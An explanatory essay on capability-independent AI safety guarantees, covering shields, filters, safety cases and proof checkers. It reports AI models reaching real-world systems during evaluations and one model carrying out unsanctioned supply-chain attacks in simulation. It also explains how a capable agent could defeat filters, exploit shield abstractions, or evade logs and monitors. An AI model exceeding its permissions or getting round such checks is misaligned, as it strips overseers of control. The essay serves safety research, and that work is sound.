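# Which AI safety guarantees can hold whatever the system's capability

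## What would it mean for a guarantee not to depend on capability?

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that, if certain listed assumptions hold, a named bad outcome cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. Engineers also give guarantees for lifts, but an AI system, unlike a lift, may look for ways around its safeguards, and newer systems are better at this. Capability here means how well a system can find and carry out ways to reach an outcome, across the tasks that matter for the guarantee.

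Researchers have proposed several safety measures that should work however capable the system becomes. A shield blocks or replaces an agent's actions when they could lead to breaking the rules. A proof checker accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof of its safety. A sandbox limits what a program can read, change and reach. A monitor checks what the system does or writes for signs of harm. Incentive designs try to leave the system with no reason to resist shutdown. Saying that any of these is independent of capability is a strong claim, and we need to define it before we can test it.

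### Two places where capability enters

Most guarantees are conditionals. Let π be a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it has observed, and let Π be the class of policies that the guarantee covers. The guarantee then reads:

$$\text{for every } \pi \in \Pi:\ \text{if } A_1,\dots,A_k \text{ hold, then } P(\text{bad outcome}) \le \varepsilon$$

A guarantee can depend on capability through Π, the class of policies it covers. Suppose a company tries ten thousand hostile prompts on a model and sees no failure. That result covers this model's policy and perhaps those of very similar models. A stronger successor follows a different policy, outside Π, so the test gives no information about it. A theorem about every possible rule for turning observations into actions covers any system's policy, whether the system arrives at its actions through superintelligence or by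 luck. Some theorems about shields have this form.

Capability can also affect a guarantee by making its assumptions less likely to hold. Whatever the policy, the overall chance of the bad outcome is at most ε plus the chance that some assumption fails. If a proof gives an ε of one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the system can tamper with the computer running the safety check, the overall bound is about 1%. That 1% may rise as the system improves, even though the theorem remains true.

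A guarantee is capability-independent if its conclusion covers every possible system and its assumptions do not become less likely as the system gets stronger. Many theorems meet only one of these conditions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives an example, an informal theorem that developers will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The design puts the AI in an inner box inside an outer one, with a shutdown button within reach of any system that escapes the inner box. The theorem assumes that for every dangerous level of capability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner box. It also assumes that developers would first try a system between those two levels, that this system would immediately escape and press the button, and that the developers would then stop building stronger systems. The proof is short, and the difficulty is in justifying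 the assumptions, which the paper calls "rather strong". A single large jump in capability could take developers past the intermediate levels without their ever building a system that presses the button.

### The same filter, a stronger search

A true statement about a safety measure can stop being useful even though the measure hasn't changed. Suppose a filter inspects each action an agent proposes, and one random action in a million is a harmful one that the filter passes. An agent that tries 1,000 random actions gets at least one harmful action through with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000, or about 0.1%.

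Now suppose an agent wants a harmful action to pass and can predict the filter's verdicts. It searches ten million candidates privately and submits one that it expects to pass. The chance that the search finds one that passes is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The filter's error rate on random actions is still one in a million, but that rate bounded the risk only for policies that pick at random and do not pick too often. Making the filter a thousand times more accurate would cut this agent's chance to about 1%, but an agent that searched a thousand times more candidates, or searched more cleverly, could raise it again.

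Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argued in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) that strong optimisation makes the difference between 99.99% and 100% matter in practice, although a scientist can usually ignore it. For example, a random draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 only a few times in 100,000, but the largest of enough draws will almost certainly exceed 4.

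Garrabrant's essay opens with a number puzzle that bears on the filter, perhaps unintentionally. The number 82,000 contains only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. When Garrabrant wrote, nobody had found a number above 1 with this property in all of those bases and base 6, or proved that none exists. One reader correctly objected that the example works against the essay, because if no such number exists, building a superintelligence will not change that. Search makes rare things easy to find, but it cannot find something that does not exist, so a filter that passes no harmful actions would hold against any amount of search. Garrabrant asks for the kind of understanding engineers have of steam engines, not certainty that a whole AI system is safe, which he calls "an impossibly high standard".

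A large number of ordinary queries can turn up some of the failures that an adversary would search for. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compute the risk of a deployment with the same kind of formula, one minus the product, over all queries, of the chance that each query does not produce the bad behaviour. Developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed models answer billions a day, so deployment can include one-in-a-million queries that testing is likely to miss. The researchers found that the risk from the worst queries grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they could extrapolate from small tests. Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This is useful for ordinary traffic, but the method assumes that test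 and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and an adversary who searches for the filter's mistakes breaks that assumption.

### Robustness to scale

A few months before that essay, Garrabrant (2018) said in *Robustness to Scale* that any proposal for an AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capability changes.

Robustness to scaling up means that safety does not depend on the system staying below some level of power. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining that the system actually maximises whatever it is optimising for. For example, designers might add restrictions so that the best way to do a task has a side effect they want. A more capable system finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect no longer occurs.

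A design lacks robustness to scaling down if it is safe only when the system is good enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on that. It behaves well if its predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors multiply as it stacks one predicted person on another, and it may end up pursuing a goal that looks random. A later post from the research company Conjecture, *robustness to scaling down more important than i thought*, recast this as robustness to catastrophic failure in one part of a design. Capability-independence as defined above covers only increases in capability, so a guarantee that needs accurate predictions could satisfy it and still leave a weak system dangerous.

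Robustness to relative scale concerns parts of a system whose capabilities have to improve together. If a planner suggests plans and a verifier checks them for problems, and only the planner improves, it may produce plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, as in the filter example.

Garrabrant thought AI was early on its growth curve and expected large differences in capability to arrive quickly, so he worried about designs that lacked these properties. He did not claim that every design must have them, and he accepted that people may end up depending on less robust systems, which they would then have to avoid overstretching.

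Relative scale drew the most disagreement. The commenter adamShimi doubted that it was as fundamental as the other two, because developers who train two parts by the same method have no general reason to expect very different strengths. Another commenter argued that developers can often measure relative capability and back the measurement with theory. That commenter's own scheme assumed only that one more small training step does not make a model much better. The reply was that proposing and checking are different tasks, and training may improve one faster than the other. The commenter agreed that such a weak assumption is rarely enough. Measurement answers Garrabrant's concern for two systems that already exist, but it gives much less evidence about two that nobody has trained yet.

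### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a stricter standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a wiki page last updated in April 2016. He asks what the AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If it would do something terrible, he counts that as a bug in the code now, however far the real system is from such power.

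Yudkowsky's reason is mostly that designers cannot reliably put an upper limit on what an advanced system will be able to do or how quickly it will react, so a design should not depend on their guesses. He compares the case to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the code even if no such alignment were due for a century. A programmer with a pause button is likewise a weak safeguard, because the programmer may be too slow. He would rather have the AI detect that it has gained a new ability and wait for approval before using it. If a system is searching for a way past its security measures, something has already gone wrong, even if the search is sure to fail.

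Physical barriers can still serve as a second line of defence. The builders of an AI designed not to seek unapproved contact with the outside world might still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They should design the AI assuming that every such barrier will fail, then design the barriers for the case where the AI misbehaves anyway.

In a thread under *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one commenter asked whether a design must also stay safe if only one part became omniscient. The commenter thought this ambitious and perhaps unnecessary, because large gaps in capability between parts were unlikely to develop unnoticed. The reply was that the system should then detect such a gap and limit the stronger part or suspend itself.

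No real system will be omniscient, either. *The Power of Intelligence* uses chaos theory to show that some abilities have provable limits, because atomic-scale uncertainty grows until some large-scale motion becomes unpredictable to any intelligence. A guarantee based on such a limit would fail Yudkowsky's test but still be capability-independent, since improving an AI does not change the laws of physics. However, it would rule out only harms that require an impossible prediction, and most of the harms that worry people do not.

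### Claims that rest on inability

Some safety claims are not meant to pass such tests, because they amount to "the model cannot do this yet". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI to a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. The paper rates tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities. For such claims, the class Π contains only what this particular model can do. The wording can hide how narrow that is. An example claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system as "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified".

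Such inability claims can quickly become false. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, running with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Developers sometimes withdraw an inability claim before release. *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI determined that an upcoming model was capable enough to need additional safety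 measures before launch.

Developers can also try to keep an inability claim true by limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many methods for this but warns that they are not always reliable or competitive. An inability claim that is true of two systems separately may still not hold when they work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone can reach it together when the goal needs a combination of abilities. For example, one agent might have a password and the other a connection to the server.

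### Six types of assumption

Measures that aim higher than inability still have premises, and most of these belong to six types.

A proof of a guarantee assumes that its world model, the mathematical description of the environment, covers everything the system can affect. The proof doesn't apply to anything the description leaves out. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. So this assumption can fail even when the system isn't brilliant, though a stronger system has more ways to break it because it can affect more things.

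A safety guarantee assumes that its specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe, expresses what its writers mean. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can fully translate a developer's intent into a formal objective, and that strong optimisation may turn the remaining gap into a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. This is persuasive for something as broad as human preferences, but less so for a narrow rule, such as a ban on writing to one folder, where the writers may well be able to say exactly what they mean. A weak system may never reach the situations where the wording and the intent differ.

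The guarantee assumes that the trusted base, meaning the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for it to hold, has no exploitable error. The AI affects whether an error is found, but not whether one exists. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models found attack paths that AISI had not intentionally put there. In practice, people often assume only that nobody will find an error, which is a much weaker assumption than that none exists.

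Some guarantees rest on the assumption that a problem is too hard to solve. Here too, it is easy to confuse a mathematical fact with what people have managed so far. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula built from three-variable clauses. They hypothesized that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered. The hypothesis had been false all along, but only now could someone write down the faster algorithm.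 The theorist Lance Fortnow explains the limits of the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm gives no improvement for the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and the other hardness results that researchers had derived from the hypothesis may still be true. A guarantee of this type therefore has to name the exact problem it relies on.

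A guarantee may assume that the checker is strong enough relative to the system, which makes Garrabrant's relative scale a premise. Whether this holds depends on the capability gap, the difference in capability between a system and whatever checks it. How large this gap can be depends on the task. Confirming each step of a written proof takes far less ability than judging whether a long plan contains a hidden trap.

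Incentive schemes and Yudkowsky's first line of defence depend most on the assumption that the system's goals are as designed. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, errors in training always cause some systematic deviation from the intended objective, however well the developers specify it. Greater capability does not by itself remove this deviation. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

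## Can a shield keep any learning agent safe?

A shield checks an agent's actions before they take effect, so it requires no assumptions about the agent's goals or skill. This makes it a good first candidate for a guarantee that does not depend on capability.

Shields for learning agents come from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number whose total over time the agent tries to maximise. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent has to balance exploration (trying new actions to gather information) against exploitation (using the actions that have worked best so far). Exploration is a safety problem because an agent may find out that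 an action is harmful only by taking it.

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states and actions. For each action in each state, it gives the reward and the probability of every next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

### Building a shield for a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out how to build a shield for such an agent. In their running example, the agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn to keep energy use low. Whatever the agent learns, it must never let the tank overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the agent must also leave the valve alone for at least three seconds after opening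 or closing it.

The designer starts by writing these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, three of the rules are:

$$G(\text{level} > 0), \qquad G(\text{level} < 100)$$

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

The fourth is the same as the third with "open" and "close" swapped. These are all safety rules in the technical sense that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank is eventually half full" is not a safety rule, because it could still come true no matter how long you have waited.

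A program then translates the rules into a safety automaton, a small machine that tracks events and records only what it needs to check the rules. Here it has to record the valve's position and how recently the valve moved. If the agent breaks a rule, the automaton enters an error state.

The shield also needs an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified model of what could happen next, without probabilities. In the tank's abstraction, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, nothing flows in when it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out either way. The abstraction has to be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real tank can do. It may include more, but this makes the shield stricter than necessary.

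Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the abstraction into a safety game. The environment chooses the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the system then chooses an action. The system loses if the automaton reaches its error state. Because the game treats the environment as an opponent, a winning strategy works for every sequence of observations the abstraction allows. The game for the tank has 602 states.

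To find the states from which the system can stay safe forever, a program starts with all the safe states. It deletes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system with no action leading back into the set. Each deletion may mean that other states must be deleted too, so the program repeats this step until it finds no more states to delete. The remaining states are the winning region W, and the system can stay in W forever from any of them. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W.

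For the tank, the result is easy to check by hand. Once the agent opens the valve, it must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flow out. Opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 99, which is still safe, but opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. So the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank could lose up to 3 litres in that time. When the tank is low, the shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. In both cases the shield intervenes several seconds before anything visibly goes wrong.

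### Before the agent or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield passes the agent's chosen action to the environment, replacing it only if it is unsafe. To reduce interference, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one. The agent needs no information about a post-posed shield, so engineers can add one after the agent has finished learning.

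Developers can't safely remove a shield once an agent has trained with it. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the safe action's reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. Penalising the blocked proposal may help, but it does not guarantee that the agent stops. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained with and without shields on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during training, but in most experiments the shielded agents learned less safe policies, even when the shield penalised blocked actions. An agent that has always had a shield may not have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself, so it could act unsafely if the shield later fails.

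### Why the proof does not mention the learning algorithm

To prove safety, suppose the game is in the winning region W. Whatever the next observation is, at least one action keeps the game in W, because the program deleted every state where this was not true. The shield allows exactly those actions, so the game stays in W whichever one the agent picks. The same argument applies at every later step. No state in W breaks the rules, so the agent never breaks them, as long as the environment stays within the abstraction.

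The argument assumes only that the agent picks an action from a list. An agent that picks at random would get the same list as a superintelligence that wants to flood the building. In the terms of the previous section, the class Π contains every policy that acts through the listed actions, so the theorem meets the first condition for capability-independence.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. Every action it blocks could lead to a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards, in at least one environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far.

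They tested their shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the researchers treated the agent, a deep neural network, as a black box, and the shield prevented every violation of its two rules about when the submarine may surface. These are small problems, but a shield only has to model the part of the world that its rules mention, so it can be much simpler than the agent it guards.

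### When a little risk is acceptable

Often no action is completely safe, or the only safe ones are useless. A delivery drone that may take no risk might never leave the ground. Researchers have therefore built shields for probabilistic safety, which are meant to keep the probability of a bad outcome within an acceptable limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the common version, the δ-shield, does not guarantee this.

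Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the chance of ever reaching a bad state from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the same chance if the agent first takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. A δ-shield, with δ between 0 and 1, allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

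One of Heck and colleagues' examples has three stages and a limit of 20% on the total risk. In each of the first two stages, the agent can make a safe move or a move with a 10% chance of disaster. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. Either risky move raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. This is less than double, so the shield allows it both times. An agent that makes both moves has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is over the limit. This can happen because the shield compares each action with the best one available at that moment and keeps no record of the risk already taken.

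The problem gets worse over longer periods. A shield that lets the agent add one percentage point of risk per step could permit a total of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 steps. An agent that picks actions at random will rarely take the riskiest permitted one every time, but an agent that has learned that risky actions bring more reward may do so. A δ-shield can therefore protect less well as the agent improves, even if the shield's model of the world is perfect.

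A shield that looks only a limited number of steps ahead has a similar weakness. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may pass every short-range check and still end up where every available action is dangerous. These shields can still help a lot in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a grid world with lava, shielded agents committed only a small number of violations with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, while the unshielded agent kept committing them throughout training.

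### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the limit on total risk is zero, the classical shield enforces the limit and leaves alone every policy that already respects it. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both.

With a limit of 0.5, their example is equivalent to a fair coin sending the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster. An agent that would take the dangerous door in only one room has a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both has a risk of 100%.

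A safe shield must stop this second agent in at least one room, say room 1. But an agent that would take the dangerous door only in room 1 has the same history and proposes the same action there, so the shield stops that agent too, although its policy was acceptable. The same argument applies to room 2.

The limit applies to everything the agent might do, but a shield can observe only what happens after the coin lands one way. A shield with access to the agent's whole policy in advance could tell the two agents apart, but it would then depend on understanding the agent, which shields are meant to avoid.

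### Three ways to compromise

Heck and colleagues describe three kinds of shield that give up part of what the theorem rules out.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching the point where the agent made it:

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_k P(\text{history up to } k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

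Here d is the agent's choice, which may be a random mix of actions. The shield intervenes only when the sum would exceed the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. In the coin example, the dangerous door in each room adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is just within the limit. So whichever way the coin lands, the shield doesn't block an agent that would take the dangerous door in either room, and that agent's total risk is 100%. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices seen so far are consistent with some safe policy.

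A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths the agent did not take. It blocks the dangerous door in both rooms until the agent has been safe enough elsewhere to offset the danger, which never happens in this example. The shield keeps every agent within the limit but also interferes with many that were already acceptable.

A saturated shield fixes in advance how the allowed risk is divided. It might permit the dangerous door only in room 1, or only in room 2, or with probability p in room 1 and up to 1 − p in room 2. The total risk is then at most 50%, and permitting any further policy would exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but give no general algorithm for finding one. Instead, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of an agent's choices one by one, permitting each choice only if the worst-case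 total risk stays within the limit. The resulting shield gets steadily closer to a saturated one and is safe at every stage.

The shield can also learn from the agent's choices during use, but it must wait until an episode ends to change its rules. If it made exceptions during an episode, it could approve room 1's dangerous door after seeing the agent in room 1, and room 2's dangerous door after seeing the agent in room 2. Each exception would pass the check, yet the agent would meet disaster in either room.

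### How the probabilistic shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks with between 15 and about 87,000 states: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries. For each task they used three risk limits and three agents, one that optimised only for reward, one trained to avoid risk and one that acted at random. Episodes lasted 50 steps. They built the offline shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour, while the online shields learned during use.

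The table gives some of their results for the agent that optimized only for reward. Each cell shows the risk of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Power management, limit 5% | Larger drone task, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 91.2% |
| Classical | 0%, 77.1% allowed | 0%, 16.0% allowed |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 47.9%, all allowed | 13.9%, 91.5% allowed |
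| Optimistic | 16.1%, all allowed | 58.6%, 96.7% allowed |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 76.7% allowed | 0%, 16.0% allowed |
| Built offline | 5.0%, 84.8% allowed | 20.0%, 74.3% allowed |
| Built online | 4.7%, 83.9% allowed | 19.7%, 73.3% allowed |

The additive δ-shield, which limits the amount an action may add to the risk rather than the factor by which it may multiply it, never intervened in the power-management task, even when the limit was 1%. In the drone task it was less restrictive than the safe shields and happened to stay within the limit, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the classical one. The two constructed shields used nearly all of the allowed risk and gave the drone far more freedom than the classical shield did. Even the slowest of them handled about 700 choices a second.

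These limits apply to a single episode. At 5% per episode, the risk over ten episodes can reach 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so a system that runs many times needs a much stricter limit. The proofs also assume that the shield has the exact value of every probability in the MDP, which is rare outside simulations.

### Shields for unknown probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) remove this last assumption in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the probabilities by taking each action in each state many times in a simulator and counting the outcomes. They use the counts to calculate an interval for each probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. The uncertainty set contains every set of probabilities that fits these intervals, and the shield has to keep the agent safe for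 the worst of them.

It does this with a violation budget, the probability of breaking the rules that the agent may still use up. The agent starts with the overall limit, and at every step it chooses an action along with a budget for each state that might come next. If y is the current budget, the shield allows a random choice ρ of actions a and budget assignments v only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu}\,[v(s')]\Big] \le y$$

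where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. (This leaves out the state of the safety automaton, which the full version also tracks.) In words, the average budget after the step must not exceed the budget before it, even with the worst probabilities in the set.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 0.10 and an action leads to state A or state B. The samples put the probability of B between 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent proposes budgets of 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. A shield that used the best estimate of 0.3 would calculate an average risk of 0.095 and allow the action. The robust shield uses 0.4, calculates 0.11 and blocks the action. The agent could then lower its budget for A to 0.03, which brings the worst case down to 0.098, provided a risk that low is achievable from A. No state may get a budget below the shield's estimate of the lowest risk achievable from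 that state.

A state in which the agent has already broken the rules must have a budget of 1. Since the budget cannot rise on average, the chance of ending in such a state is at most the starting budget. This reasoning, like the proof for the water tank, holds for every policy that obeys the shield.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, their shield allows policies that earn as much reward as any safe one, or nearly as much. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent here gives the shield more information. In the coin example, the agent has to divide its budget between the rooms before the coin lands. If it assigns 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, the shield can allow the dangerous door in room 1 and block the one in room 2. The shield enforces whatever division the agent chose, so safety doesn't depend on trusting the agent.

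They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. They took from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, set the overall confidence at 95%, and averaged the results over three training runs. Both robust shields, one given the possible transitions in advance and one not, met the required safety level wherever the researchers could build them. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Agents using a shield based on best estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was low or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few by itself to tell a 1% violation rate from a 5% one. The evidence for safety therefore comes mainly from the theorem, while the experiments show that such a shield can be practical.

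The chance that a 95% confidence interval is wrong adds to the overall risk. One version of Pacman had a risk limit of 5%, and with up to a 5% chance that some interval is wrong, the combined bound is about 10%. More samples can reduce the chance of a wrong interval, but sampling cannot prove that something never happens. Even if an outcome does not occur in 20,000 samples, a single 95% interval still includes probabilities up to about 1 in 5,400. The method therefore needs outside knowledge of either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any transition can have.

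A shield can still reduce harm without such knowledge. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds a shield from a model learned while the agent trains. The shield blocks actions similar to those that went wrong before and allows untried ones so that the agent can explore. This significantly reduced accidents in training, but the agent can still cause a new kind of accident once.

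### What has to be true outside the proof

A shield is capability-independent only if its assumptions are also just as likely to hold when the agent gets stronger. Four of these assumptions matter most, and the water tank example shows how each can fail.

The list of actions must be complete. The shield controls "open" and "close", so it offers no protection if the agent can also reach the pump's maintenance software. It also fails if the agent can switch it off or send commands to the valve directly.

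The shield must observe the state correctly. If the gauge reads 93 when the tank holds 95 litres, the shield lets the agent open the valve and the tank may overflow. In the Seaquest experiment, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield in the real world has to rely on sensors, which can be wrong and might be open to influence by the agent.

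The specification must rule out the harm people care about. The tank's rules cover the water level and the valve but not, for instance, scalding water. The shield gives the agent as much freedom as it can within those rules.

Finally, the abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the environment can do. The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from it as a win for the system in the safety game. After such a departure, the shield as they define it allows every action. A designer could add an emergency response, but the theorem would not cover it.

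A stronger agent can run into the errors in an abstraction without looking for them. Suppose that the pipe sometimes delivers 3 litres a second instead of 2, and that heating is cheapest when the tank is nearly full. A poor learner that keeps the level around 50 never floods the tank, since three seconds of extra flow make no difference there. A better learner finds that it can save money by opening the valve at 93, and one day the level reaches 102 and the tank floods. The better learner may know nothing about the pipe. It has only learned to use a part of the tank where the model is wrong, and tests with the weaker agent would not have revealed the error.

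An agent that does want to break the rules could search for such errors, as in the filter example of the previous section. A more capable agent may also find ways to affect things that the abstraction treats as fixed, such as the water pressure. In both cases, the abstraction is more likely to fail as the agent becomes more capable.

Robust shields partly avoid this problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state of their simplified model, including actions a weak agent would never try, so the data do not depend on how good the agent is. But they sample from a simulator, so any mistake in the simulator carries over to the shield. They also leave out details that do not affect safety. For Pacman, their model omits the coins, which reduces it to 4,624 states. This is harmless because the coins do not affect how the ghost moves. If the model omitted a detail that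 did affect safety and the agent could control it, a capable agent could make the real probabilities differ from the sampled ones.

For some devices, engineers can establish in advance the facts that a shield depends on. If a tank's pipe is too narrow to carry more than 2 litres a second, its gauge is reliable and the agent's only output is a wire to the shield, then improving the agent changes none of these facts. A shield on such a tank guarantees against overflow whatever the agent's capability. The guarantee could hold even for a superintelligence, which would have no more influence over the tank than a simple controller does.

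### From water tanks to general AI agents

Researchers have started to put similar checks around AI agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling tools, such as a program that sends emails or edits files. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) notes that most safeguards for them operate when the agent calls a tool. It expresses rules about sequences of calls as contracts, which state the assumptions about the environment separately from what the agent must guarantee. Stating the assumptions makes them easier to check, but they may still be false.

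*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of events into logical formulas and restricts the model's output during generation so that its tool calls obey them. On several benchmarks and with models of different sizes, the agents followed the rules every time and caused no harm. But a stronger model might still find a harmful sequence of calls that the rules permit and the benchmarks do not contain.

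Rules about sequences of actions also depend on an accurate record of what the agent has done. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to send files outside the company after it has read customer data. If the agent can read the data without leaving a trace in the log, the monitor will let it send the files. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such rules cannot be enforced without trustworthy records. A reliable gauge was enough for the water tank, but a general agent may have many ways to get the same information.

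The proof for the tank carries over to part of the problem. If every tool call has to pass through a shield, and the shield records the calls correctly, it can prevent any forbidden sequence of calls, however capable the model is. We can only infer that this also prevents the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Opening the valve has a small, known range of effects, but a permitted tool call might run a program that the agent wrote or send a message that persuades someone to act on its behalf. Extending the proof to those effects would require giving the shield a world model that includes the program and the person.

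## Can a simple checker stay sound however clever the author?

A proof checker has an easier task than a shield for a general agent, because it checks only a finite text, which either follows the rules of a logic or breaks them. Who wrote the text and why doesn't affect the result. If the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts anything false or unsafe, even a superintelligence cannot get a false statement past it.

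Let S be a statement and p any string of characters that someone offers as its proof. Soundness is then the claim

$$\text{for every } S \text{ and every } p:\ \text{if } \mathrm{Check}(S,p)=\text{accept, then } S \text{ is true}$$

The formula covers every string p, including any string an author could produce, so it holds however clever the author is. Searching harder does not help the author, just as it does not help against the filter in the first section that passes no harmful actions. But if even one string makes the checker accept a false statement, a strong enough author may find it.

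### Programs that come with proofs

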